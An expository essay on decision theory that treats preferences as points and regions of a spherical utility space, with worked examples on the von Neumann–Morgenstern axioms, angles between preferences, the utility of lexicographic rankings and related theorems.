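# Preferences as Points and Regions in a Utility Space, and the Problem of Locating a Vision of the Good

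## Preferences, utility functions and what it means to locate a value

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person likes better. For a fixed list of outcomes, a person's preferences become a row of numbers. Theorists of choice and voting can treat these numbers as coordinates, which makes a whole set of preferences a single point in a space. Whether every vision of the good already has a place in such a space, and only needs to be found, depends on what the person's ranking is like and which outcomes are on the list.

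An outcome, which economists also call a consequence, is a way things could turn out, described in enough detail to cover everything the chooser cares about. If someone cares whether she gets a job honestly, "gets the job" is too coarse a description, because "gets it honestly" and "gets it by lying" are different outcomes.

### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferring X to Y as a subjective comparison, which is different from calling X good. A preference relation records all such comparisons between pairs of options. A ≽ B means that the chooser ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them when both hold.

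Theorists usually require such a relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. For example, a person offered tea or coffee either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, so someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water also ranks tea above water.

Completeness seems less harmless when the options are not drinks but, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), that two more people learn to read and that two more people reach the age of sixty. Whether completeness holds depends largely on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferences with choices, so completeness automatically holds, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains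 the choice, and a person can lack such a judgement.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays to exchange C for B, and pays again to exchange B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and has lost 30 cents. The argument works only if she keeps paying no matter how much she has already spent, and critics have questioned that assumption.

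If the list of outcomes is finite and the relation is complete and transitive, the chooser can rank the outcomes, with ties where she is indifferent, and number them. The numbers form an ordinal utility function u, where u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Only their order matters. For three outcomes ranked from best to worst, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) represent the same preferences.

That freedom makes ordinal numbers useless for weighing risks. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the ranking of the outcomes, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

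### Lotteries and the four axioms

Comparing gambles requires knowing how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as how they rank them. Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should stick to rankings because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure strength of preference without measuring pleasure, by working it out from how people compare certain outcomes with gambles.

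A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a person prefers a week in Paris to a week in Rome, and a week in Rome to staying at home. We can ask her what chance of Paris, in a lottery between Paris and home, would make the lottery exactly as good to her as Rome for certain. If the chance must be high, she values Rome nearly as much as Paris, and if a small chance is enough, she values Rome only a little more than home.

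Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries. She has some view about Rome for certain against a coin toss between Paris and home, even if the view is indifference.
- Transitivity: her comparisons line up. If she ranks Rome above the coin toss, and the coin toss above home, she ranks Rome above home.
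- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. Some chance of Paris matches Rome.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Since she prefers Paris to Rome, she prefers "Paris on heads, home on tails" to "Rome on heads, home on tails".

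Continuity seems false to many people when the bad outcome is bad enough. Few would say they would accept any chance of death for ten dollars. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a very small chance of death. Someone who gives one value strict priority over another can also violate continuity. Independence has critics too, and someone who can't decide between two options violates completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the whole approach: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk-aversion.

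Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries with a finite list of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function u, her ranking of the lotteries matches their ranking by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem establishes only that her preferences match the results of this calculation, not that she performs it.

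### One set of preferences, many rows of numbers

Let A be Paris, B Rome and C home, and suppose the chooser finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Give the best outcome the number 1 and the worst the number 0. The utility of B has to equal the expected utility of the lottery that matches it:

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Her utilities for (A, B, C) are therefore (1, 0.7, 0), and these three numbers determine her preferences among all lotteries over the three outcomes. For example, a lottery might give an even chance of B or C. By independence, she can replace B with the lottery she finds just as good, a 70% chance of A and otherwise C. She then has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of A, and otherwise gets C. Most of the theorem's proof consists of showing that any lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome, with the worst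 otherwise, and that she prefers whichever lottery gives her the larger chance of the best.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying each utility by 10 and adding 5 changes the row to (15, 12, 5). Rome is still 70% of the way from home to Paris, since (12 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.7. An even chance of Paris or home has an expected utility of 0.5 on the first scale and 10 on the second, while Rome has 0.7 and 12, so she chooses Rome either way. The change preserves the ranking of every other pair of lotteries too, because a lottery with expected utility e on the first scale has 10e + 5 on the second, which is larger whenever e is larger.

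Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation: u′ = au + b, where a is greater than zero. The second half of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with zero in different places and different-sized degrees. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and (15, 12, 5) likewise does not show that Paris is three times as good as home.

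A second person would accept a 40% chance of Paris in place of Rome, so her row is (1, 0.4, 0). She ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first person, so the same ordinal utility function could represent both. But if each had to choose between Rome and a 60% chance of Paris with home otherwise, the first would take Rome and the second would gamble. Because they choose differently, no rescaling can turn one row into the other.

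A utility function also doesn't show whether one person would be more satisfied than another. Two people can both have the row (1, 0.7, 0) even if one would be thrilled with Paris and the other would find it only the least bad of three dull options. Comparing their satisfaction requires assumptions beyond the four axioms.

### Three things called "utility space"

Researchers use the phrase "utility space" for at least three different objects, and a "point" means something different in each.

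In the first, a point is a whole set of preferences. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) starts from voting, where the outcomes are candidates and each voter has a row of utilities. Many rows express the same preferences, so the paper treats them all as one point. With three outcomes, one can plot each row in ordinary three-dimensional space. Rows that share a set of preferences, such as (1, 0.7, 0) and (15, 12, 5), lie on a half-plane, a flat sheet with one straight edge. The sheet without its edge is a single point of the utility space. The edge, where all three numbers are equal, is the point for someone who is indifferent among the outcomes. With four outcomes, the points other than indifference form the surface of a sphere. Below, "utility space" means this one unless otherwise noted.

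In negotiation research, each dimension of the space is usually an issue the parties have to settle, and each point is a possible contract, so "outcome space" is a better name for it than "utility space". A utility function gives each point a value, which can be pictured as its height in a landscape. Ito, Hattori and Klein, in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, object to the common assumption that a contract's value is the sum of the values of its parts. In their example, engineers negotiating over the design of a car can't just add the value of the carburetor to the value of the engine. When values don't simply add up, the landscape can have many separate hills.

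The third object is a diagram from bargaining theory in which each axis measures a different person's utility. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used it to work out what two people should expect from a deal. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the deal is the point (12, 5). Nash's solution is the available point with the largest product of gains, here 60. We can't conclude from these figures that Bill did better than Jack, because each man's utility has its own scale. The origin of each scale is also arbitrary, as Roth (1977) notes in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, so Nash could put zero at the point where no deal takes place.

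The two travellers show how different these objects are. In the utility space, each traveller is a point. In the outcome space, the points are Paris, Rome and home, and each traveller assigns her own utilities to them. In a bargaining diagram that keeps their 0-to-1 scales, Rome is the point (0.7, 0.4), whose coordinates are the two travellers' utilities for it.

### Two ways to locate a vision of the good

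"Vision of the good" is ambiguous too. It can mean a complete ranking of outcomes by value or the ideal, which is the outcome ranked first. Locating a ranking means finding its point in the utility space, while locating an ideal means finding one outcome in the outcome space.

A person can do either without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, someone has to choose one of five objects, A to E. If she knows that she prefers A to all the rest, she doesn't need to rank the other four. She has found her ideal, but her full ranking is still unsettled, since there are 24 ways to order the other four even without ties, and each order is compatible with endless differences in strength of preference.

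The reverse happens when the list is long. If a contract has ten issues with ten possible settings each, there are ten billion possible contracts. A negotiator might be able to write down the exact rule by which she values any contract, which fixes her point in the utility space, and still not know which contract is best.

A person can also know the ideal without knowing how to reach it. A chess player ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, so her ranking and her ideal are clear, but she still has trouble choosing a move. Hammond (2026) points out in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that even the strongest programs can fully analyse only a small proportion of the possible continuations.

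### Outcomes missing from the list

All of this assumes a fixed list of outcomes, because a utility function assigns values only to the outcomes on its list. The row (1, 0.7, 0) has entries for Paris, Rome and home. If someone now suggests a week in Lisbon, the row has no entry for it, so Lisbon's utility is undefined.

A missing entry is different from a utility of zero. The rows (1, 0.7, 0), (15, 12, 5) and (0, −0.3, −1) all represent the same preferences. If Lisbon is given a zero, it ties with home, the worst outcome, on the first scale, ranks below everything on the second, and ties with Paris on the third. A zero therefore gives Lisbon a definite rank, which depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. If the entry is missing, Lisbon has no rank, and rescaling can't supply one.

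It therefore matters who draws up the list of outcomes. It could include every logically possible outcome, every outcome an outside modeller recognises, or only those the chooser recognises herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory favours the chooser's own list when the aim is to describe her reasoning, because she may be unaware of some outcomes on the other lists.

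The chooser has listed and valued Paris, Rome and home. She can describe Lisbon as an outcome but has not valued it. She knows roughly what a week there would involve, but has never compared it with the others. If asked, she may give a number, but it need not reflect a value she already held. There are also outcomes that nobody has described, and we can't even ask her about those.

An outcome that nobody had foreseen can become one that people can describe but have not yet valued. Hammond describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. It considers the cost of drilling, perhaps the cost of a stronger pump, and the effect of more water on local prices for water, crops and labour. It may become evident only afterwards that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. The agency can then describe that outcome, but it still has to find out how much water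 the neighbours would lose and decide how much their loss matters.

A visiting geologist might have seen the problem on the first day, so someone else could have listed the outcome that the agency missed. Economists have usually modelled such gaps from the position of someone like the geologist, using a master list that includes whatever the chooser overlooks. Hammond rejects the master list because something may happen that no modeller had thought of either, and instead lets the chooser's model grow in ways nobody can specify in advance.

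A person can take a gap in her list into account only if she suspects the list is incomplete. She can then ask how likely a surprise is and whether it would probably be good or bad, but she can't compare it with a week in Rome on its merits, because she has no description of it.

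## Every preference over four options as a point on a sphere

For a fixed list of outcomes, the utility space has a definite shape, which lets us measure how far apart two people's preferences are and how much of the space lies close to any given preference. Durand and colleagues worked out the geometry with elections in mind, where a voter may have to act without knowing how the others will vote.

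### From rows of numbers to a sphere

A voter's utilities for four candidates form a point in four-dimensional space. Points that are positive affine transformations of one another express the same preferences, and the construction merges them in two steps.

Adding a constant to all four utilities doesn't change her preferences, so we can subtract the mean and work only with rows that add up to zero. Any three entries in such a row determine the fourth, so these rows form a three-dimensional space. Multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change her preferences either. The positive multiples of a row lie along a ray from the origin, and the point on the ray at distance 1 from the origin can represent them all. These points form a sphere, so two numbers, like a latitude and a longitude, are enough to specify her preferences over four candidates and all the lotteries between them.

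A voter who is indifferent among all four options is not on the sphere. Subtracting the mean turns her row into (0, 0, 0, 0), which cannot be scaled to length 1, so she gets a separate point.

With m options, the same two steps produce a sphere of dimension m − 2, plus the point for total indifference. For three options, the sphere is a circle. For two options, it is a pair of points, one for each possible favourite, because there is only one gap between utilities and no other gap to compare it with. Mathematicians call a space built by merging equivalent points a quotient space.

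The first traveller's row for Paris, Rome and home was (1, 0.7, 0). Its mean is 0.567, and subtracting the mean gives (0.433, 0.133, −0.567). The length of that row is

√(0.433² + 0.133² + 0.567²) = 0.726

and dividing by it gives (0.597, 0.184, −0.781). Her other row, (15, 12, 5), has a mean of 10.667. Subtracting it gives (4.333, 1.333, −5.667), which has length 7.257, and dividing by the length gives (0.597, 0.184, −0.781) again. The second traveller's row, (1, 0.4, 0), becomes (0.749, −0.094, −0.656), a different point on the circle.

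The point for total indifference, (0, 0, 0), makes it hard to measure distances. The rows (1, 0.7, 0), (0.1, 0.07, 0) and (0.01, 0.007, 0) all express the first traveller's preferences, but they get ever closer to that point. The same is true of everybody else's preferences, so no distance can separate the indifference point from the rest of the space. Durand and colleagues leave it out and measure distances only on the sphere.

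### The angle between two preferences

They measure along the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two points is the angle between the arrows that run to them from the centre. If u and v are two people's rows, each with mean zero and length 1, the distance is

d(u, v) = arccos(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ)

Two people with the same preferences are 0° apart. Two people with opposite preferences of the same relative strengths are 180° apart. The sum in the brackets is the correlation coefficient between the two rows.

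Durand and colleagues give a pair of rows for three options: (0, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). The first person likes option 2 best and option 3 least, with option 1 exactly halfway between. The second likes option 1 best and option 3 least, with option 2 about three quarters of the way from option 3 to option 1. The products of their entries are 0, 0.156 and 0.561, which add up to 0.717. Rounding in the printed entries makes the lengths slightly different from 1, and correcting for that gives 0.715, or an angle of about 44°. By the same formula, the two travellers are about 20° apart.

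The angle between two people's preferences also determines how often they disagree about random offers to replace one lottery with another. Such an offer raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the changes add up to zero, so the offer is an arrow in the same space as the mean-zero rows of utilities. A person welcomes it if its arrow makes an angle of less than 90° with her row, and dislikes it if the angle is more than 90°. Durand and colleagues compare her row to a gradient, the direction in which a hillside climbs most steeply. Two people whose rows are at an angle θ disagree about an offer only if its arrow falls within 90° of one row and not the other. If the direction of the offer is uniformly random, the chance of that is θ/180. The pair at 44° disagree about roughly a quarter of such offers, and the two travellers about one in nine.

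Economists who estimate preferences from choices want this kind of link. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) uses a notion of closeness under which, if one person strictly prefers x to y, anyone with sufficiently close preferences makes the same choice, even when the options on offer differ slightly from x and y. The angle also has this property, because if a person strictly welcomes an offer, a small enough turn of her arrow still leaves it less than 90° from the offer.

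### Why the sphere is round

Scaling each row to length 1 is only one way to pick a representative for each set of preferences. We could instead rescale each row so that its lowest entry is −1 and its highest is 1. For three options, the representatives then lie on six edges of a cube, which form a closed loop with corners, and distances along the loop don't match angles on the circle. The angle could therefore be a result of how we chose to write the rows down.

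For four or more options, Durand and colleagues prove that it is not, given two conditions. The first is that a shortest path between two preferences that are not exact opposites keeps every comparison of lotteries on which both ends agree. They illustrate this with Betty persuading Alice, whose preferences change gradually from her own to Betty's. Unless Betty argues in a very roundabout way, Alice should take a shortest path, and she shouldn't give up along the way a judgement that they shared from the start. The second condition is that relabelling the options changes no distances. For example, if Alice and Betty each swap their utilities for candidates 1 and 2, the distance between their preferences stays the same.

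The theorem concerns Riemannian metrics, which measure a path by adding up the lengths of tiny steps, each calculated by a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The only Riemannian metrics that satisfy both conditions are the angle and its constant multiples, such as the same angle in radians.

The preferences that keep everything two people agree on are those along the great-circle arc between their two preferences, together with total indifference. (A great circle cuts a sphere in half, like the equator.) The first condition therefore means that great-circle arcs are the shortest paths. A nineteenth-century theorem by Eugenio Beltrami then implies that the space curves equally everywhere. Since the space is closed up like a sphere, this means it is round.

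That still allows distortion. If differences over candidate 1 counted double, the original space would be stretched in one direction, but great-circle arcs would still be the shortest paths. The second condition rules this out by requiring all candidates to count equally.

The proof does not work for three options. The space is then a circle, where only one shortest path connects two points that are not opposite, so the first condition excludes very little. The loop of cube edges also satisfies both conditions. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the travellers at (1, 0.7, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) are 0.3 apart along the loop, as are two people at (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0), but the angles are 19.6° for the first pair and 17.0° for the second. The two conditions do not determine whether the pairs are equally far apart, so the 44° and 20° above depend on a convention in a way that angles between preferences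 over four options do not.

Durand and colleagues' theorem also applies only to Riemannian distances. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, treat rival moral theories as points in the same kind of space, where each entry is how strongly a theory favours an option. They consider the straight-line distance, the sum of the gaps between entries, and the largest single gap. They lean towards the first, partly because it treats all directions equally, but they concede that it "is not obviously correct for this space". Someone who cares only about the largest disagreement between two people has a reason to use the largest gap instead, and the theorem doesn't show that she is mistaken.

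### Twenty-four orders, twenty-four regions

A voter who ranks the candidates without saying how strongly she prefers one to another can be placed only in a region of the sphere. Voters who are indifferent between candidates 1 and 2 lie on a great circle, which separates those who prefer 1 from those who prefer 2. Four candidates make six pairs, and the six great circles cut the sphere into 24 triangles, one for each ranking without ties. Relabelling the candidates can carry any triangle onto any other without changing distances, so the triangles are all the same size and each covers about 4.2% of the sphere.

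On an edge of a triangle, a voter has exactly one tie. At a corner she has only two levels of utility. The triangle for the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has corners where she

- prefers candidate 1 and ties the other three;
- ties 1 and 2 above a tie between 3 and 4;
- ties 1, 2 and 3, and dislikes only 4.

Voters in the same triangle can have very different preferences. A voter with the row (1, 0.02, 0.01, 0) cares about almost nothing except getting candidate 1 elected. A voter with (1, 0.99, 0.98, 0) would accept nearly anyone but candidate 4. They rank the candidates identically but are 69° apart. A third voter, with (0.99, 1, 0.98, 0), has a different favourite from the second voter but is less than 1° away from her.

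A voter's position inside her triangle also shows which of her rankings would change most easily. A voter who ranks the candidates 1, 4, 3, 2, with utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, is 5° from the edge where 3 and 2 tie and 27° from the edge where 1 and 4 tie. Durand and colleagues point out that the Mallows model, an older way to describe an electorate clustered around a typical ranking, cannot represent this because its centre is a whole ranking instead of a point inside that ranking's triangle.

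### How much of the sphere lies near one point

We can measure how likely a random point on the sphere is to land near a given preference, since the chance of hitting it exactly is zero. "Random" here means uniform, so patches of equal area have equal chances. The points within an angle θ of the preference form a cap, like the part of the Earth north of some latitude. For four options, the cap's share of the sphere is (1 − cos θ)/2. At 30°, that is (1 − 0.866)/2, or about 6.7%.

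Thirty degrees is a fairly loose standard. Two people that far apart disagree about one in six of the random offers described above. Yet with more options, a cap of the same angle becomes a tiny part of the sphere. The general formula, which *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) derives for a different purpose, becomes for m options

share = ∫₀^θ sin^(m−3) φ dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sin^(m−3) φ dφ

The points at an angle φ from the given preference form a ring whose size is proportional to sin^(m−3) φ. The upper integral adds up the rings inside the cap, and the lower one adds up all the rings on the sphere. For four options the exponent is 1, so the ring at 30° is half the size of the ring at 90°. For twelve options the exponent is 9, so the ring at 30° is (1/2)⁹, or 1/512, the size of the ring at 90°. With twelve options, nearly all of the sphere is therefore far from any given point, and most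 of it is at roughly a right angle to that point.

For twelve options, the two integrals come to 0.0001098 and 0.8127, so the share is 0.0135%, or about 1 in 7,400. An equivalent formula based on the beta distribution, from *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (2024), gives the same result.

| Number of options | Dimension of the sphere | Share within 30° of a given preference | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
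| 3 | 1 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.3% | 78 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.27% | 370 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.0135% | 7,400 |

Rankings also become more specific as options are added, and much faster. Twelve options have 479,001,600 strict orders, so each order's region covers about one part in 479 million of the space. But the regions are long and thin, and two people who rank all twelve options identically can still be almost 85° apart. A complete ranking of many options therefore rules out almost the whole space but may still leave a large error in estimating how much each difference between options matters.

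### Uniform preferences and real ones

The figure of one in 7,400 measures the size of a patch on a sphere. It doesn't mean that a person would have to meet thousands of people to find someone who shares her outlook. Finding out how many people have preferences in that patch would take surveys and experiments, and Durand and colleagues say that they are not trying to do this.

Voting theorists often test electoral systems on an imaginary electorate called the Impartial Culture, in which each voter draws a strict order of the candidates at random and all orders are equally likely. Infinitely many distributions over utilities would produce those equal chances, but the uniform distribution on the sphere is a principled choice among them. Researchers can use it as a neutral baseline to see where voters in a real electorate are more concentrated than they would be if spread uniformly.

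Real people's preferences may cluster heavily. If the four options are prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30, nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so their preferences fall in the same one of the 24 triangles. For a polarised electorate, Durand and colleagues suggest the von Mises–Fisher distribution, in which the density of voters at an angle θ from a central point is proportional to e^(κ cos θ), and a larger κ means tighter clustering. With four options and κ = 10, about 74% of voters lie within 30° of the centre, compared with 6.7% of a uniform population.

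The authors don't insist on the round sphere for every purpose. They think it natural for an analyst who knows that the candidates stand on a left–right spectrum to build that into the model, even though the candidates are then no longer interchangeable.

### Splitting one outcome into two

Both the angles and the percentages depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If we split option 3 into two versions that differ only in a detail neither person in the 44° pair cares about, each person's row has four entries, with her utility for option 3 appearing twice. The angle between the two people falls to 37°, although neither has changed her mind. If we split option 1 instead, the angle rises to 50°.

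This happens because the mean and the length count an outcome twice if it appears twice. Repeating option 3, which both people put last, makes them look more alike, while repeating option 1, which they disagree about, makes them look less alike. With more copies, the angle between their preferences approaches 27° for option 3 and 59° for option 1. Adding a fifth option also reduces the share of the sphere within 30° of any point from 6.7% to 2.9%, whether or not anyone cares about the new distinction.

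One person can settle the list by dividing outcomes only until she no longer cares about the differences. This may not work for two people. If Alice cares whether a candidate won honestly and Betty doesn't, their shared list has to include the distinction for Alice, which gives Betty duplicate entries.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, a post on how to combine utility functions, calls immunity to such duplicates "cloning indifference". A method has this property if it treats options as a single option whenever they are equivalent on every utility function being combined. According to the companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: examples*, scaling each row to run from 0 to 1 has the property, but giving all rows the same spread, as the sphere does, lacks it. If home splits into two equally good versions, the first traveller's row on the 0-to-1 scale becomes (1,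 0.7, 0, 0), with Rome still at 0.7, while on the sphere all her numbers change.

Weighting the options restores the 44° angle if each half of option 3 counts half as much as options 1 and 2 in the mean, the length and the products. MacAskill and colleagues need similar weights for their own method, and suggest using the probabilities a decision-maker would have given the options before she had any evidence. But unequal weights violate the second condition of the uniqueness theorem, which requires all options to count equally, so the modeller has to justify her choice of weights on grounds other than the theorem.

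### Why the sphere can't compare two people's intensities

Scaling every row to mean zero and length 1 gives each person a single official set of numbers, but Durand and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers between people. The scaling gives every row the same length, however much is at stake for the person. In the pair at 44°, option 3 has −0.71 for the first person and −0.79 for the second, but this does not show that the second person dislikes it more. Moving from option 1 to option 2 raises the first person's number by 0.71 and lowers the second's by 0.35, and we cannot weigh this gain against this loss either.

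The restriction matters as soon as someone tries to decide for both people. Adding their numbers gives option 1 a total of 0.57 and option 2 a total of 0.93, so option 2 wins. If we multiply the second person's row by 3, the totals become 1.71 and 1.37, and option 1 wins. Any multiplier above about 2 does this. The multiplication moves neither person's point, so the points are still 44° apart.

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless recommend the same scaling for combining people's utilities, or rival moral theories, into one decision. A row whose entries are all equal has no effect on a joint decision, so they measure a person's influence by the distance from her row to the nearest such row. Scaling every row to the same distance gives everyone equal influence by this measure.

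This conflicts with Durand and colleagues' warning less than it seems to. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes for such a scaling: to state how strong people's preferences really are relative to each other, to treat people fairly whatever the true comparison is, or to provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. The warning rules out using the sphere alone for the first purpose. The other two also require the premise that each person ought to have equal influence, which is a claim about fairness and has to come from somewhere other than the preferences themselves. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether, for moral theories, equal say has any bearing on the true comparison.

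Economists have also looked for a shared unit outside the utilities themselves. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, begin with people whose utility rises by t whenever they receive t more units of some good. For each of these people, a utility difference of 1 is the value of one more unit of that good. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea to abstract "virtual commodities", which need not be things anyone could buy, and count utilities as comparable when the same virtual commodity can serve as the unit for everyone. They do not claim that the resulting numbers measure how satisfied people feel. Some groups have no common unit, while others have several. Different units generally lead to different rankings of what is best for the group, so choosing between them takes further economic or moral argument.

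## Strict priorities and other rankings that no utility function represents

Some people can compare any two options and never contradict themselves, yet no utility function represents their preferences. One example is a car buyer who will not give up any safety for any amount of money. Each car has a crash-test score s, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and leaves her with m pounds after she pays. She takes the car with the higher score and considers the money only if the scores are equal. A car that scores 0.801 and leaves her with nothing beats one that scores 0.8 and leaves her with £50,000.

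Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The ranking is complete and transitive, which would be enough for a utility function to represent it if there were finitely many cars.

### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that when options are described by continuously varying quantities such as s and m, a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function if the ranking is also continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges to x and each of them is at least as good as y, x is at least as good as y too, and the same holds for "at least as bad". Debreu's condition is about changing the outcomes themselves, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which is about changing the probabilities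 in a lottery.

A buyer who values each car at 100,000s + m meets all three conditions. She would give up 0.01 of safety for anything over £1,000. The safety-first buyer violates continuity. A series of cars might score 0.81, 0.801, 0.8001 and so on, with each leaving her no money. She prefers every one of them to a car that scores 0.8 and leaves her £1,000. But the series converges to a car that scores 0.8 and leaves her no money, and she prefers the car that leaves her £1,000 to that one.

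This doesn't yet rule out a utility function. Debreu's conditions guarantee a continuous one, but a ranking that violates them might still have one with jumps, and ruling that out takes a separate proof.

### Too many safety levels, too few fractions

Suppose some function U gives every car a number, with higher numbers for cars the buyer prefers.

1. Pick any safety score s. She prefers a car with that score and £1 left over to one with the same score and £0, so U(s, 1) is greater than U(s, 0). The numbers between the two form an interval that belongs to s.
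2. Pick a higher score t. She prefers (t, 0) to (s, 1), so U(t, 0) is greater than U(s, 1). The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s.
3. Every interval, however short, contains a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one fraction from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, no two safety scores get the same fraction.
4. We can list all the fractions one after another, for example by the size of numerator plus denominator. If each safety score had its own fraction, we could list all the safety scores too. But Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list contains every number between 0 and 1, because from any list we can construct a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second, and so on.

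So U cannot exist. The proof uses only two amounts of money and does not assume that U is continuous. The contradiction comes entirely from the safety scale.

If testers rate cars from one to five stars instead, the same buyer has a utility function:

U = stars + m/(m + 1)

The fraction is always less than 1, so no amount of money makes up for a missing star. A four-star car that leaves her with nothing gets 4, and a three-star car that leaves her with a billion pounds gets slightly less than 4. A utility function can represent this kind of ranking even with infinitely many safety levels, as long as we can list them. We give the first level on the list an interval of length 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, which add up to a total length of at most 1, and arrange the intervals without overlap in order of safety.

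A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when we can list some of the options so that, for any x preferred to y, an option z on the list satisfies x ≻ z ≽ y. For the safety-first buyer, such a list would need at least one car for every possible score, and there are too many possible scores to list. A real laboratory reports scores to a limited number of decimal places, so she does have a utility function for choices between actual cars.

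### Strict priority under risk

Even with only three outcomes, no utility function can represent a strict priority for safety once lotteries are included. Let A be a safe car with £10,000 left over, B the same car with nothing left over, and C an unsafe car with £10,000 left over. The row (3, 2, 1) represents her ranking of A, B and C. But suppose she also prefers B to any lottery between A and C that has some chance of C, however small. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, a lottery with probability p of A and otherwise C has expected utility p. Since she prefers B to every such lottery with p below 1, u(B) must be at least as large as every number below 1. But she prefers A to B, so u(B) must also be less than 1, and no number meets both conditions.

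On the circle of preferences over three outcomes, the rows (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0.999, 0) come closer and closer to her attitude. They approach (1, 1, 0), but someone at that point is indifferent between A and B, and she isn't.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, vectors (lists of numbers) can represent her utilities. She compares two vectors by their first entries and uses later entries only to break ties. Here, with safety first and money second, let A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). A lottery with a 99.9999% chance of A and otherwise C has expected utility (0.999999, 1), so she prefers B, whose first entry is larger. With n outcomes, the vectors never need more than n − 1 entries.

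Using vectors therefore restores the expected-utility calculation and gives a definite answer to every comparison. Geometrically, the buyer is at the point (1, 1, 0) with an arrow attached. The arrow points towards the preferences that rank A above B, which breaks the tie.

Unlike an ordinary utility function, these vectors give no exchange rate between safety and money, because no amount of money would make up for a loss of safety. The money entries also have less meaning than ordinary utilities. We can add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any choice, since the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. If safety varies continuously, exact ties almost never happen, so a buyer who says she also cares about money will almost never act on that concern, which is a reason to doubt that many people have this ranking. Someone who insists on a minimum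 standard of safety and then looks at the price distinguishes only two levels of safety, and her ranking of cars has a utility function like the one for stars.

### Endless futures

Strict priority is unusual, but the same proof applies to a view that many moral philosophers have held. Henry Sidgwick thought that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, and Frank Ramsey attributed any preference for earlier generations to "the weakness of the imagination".

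Economists represent an endless future as an infinite stream of numbers, one for the wellbeing of each generation. They then look for a ranking of these streams that meets two conditions. Equal treatment means that swapping the wellbeing of two generations leaves the stream just as good. The Pareto principle means that a stream is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. Adding up the numbers satisfies both conditions when the number of generations is finite, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical function satisfies both when it is infinite.

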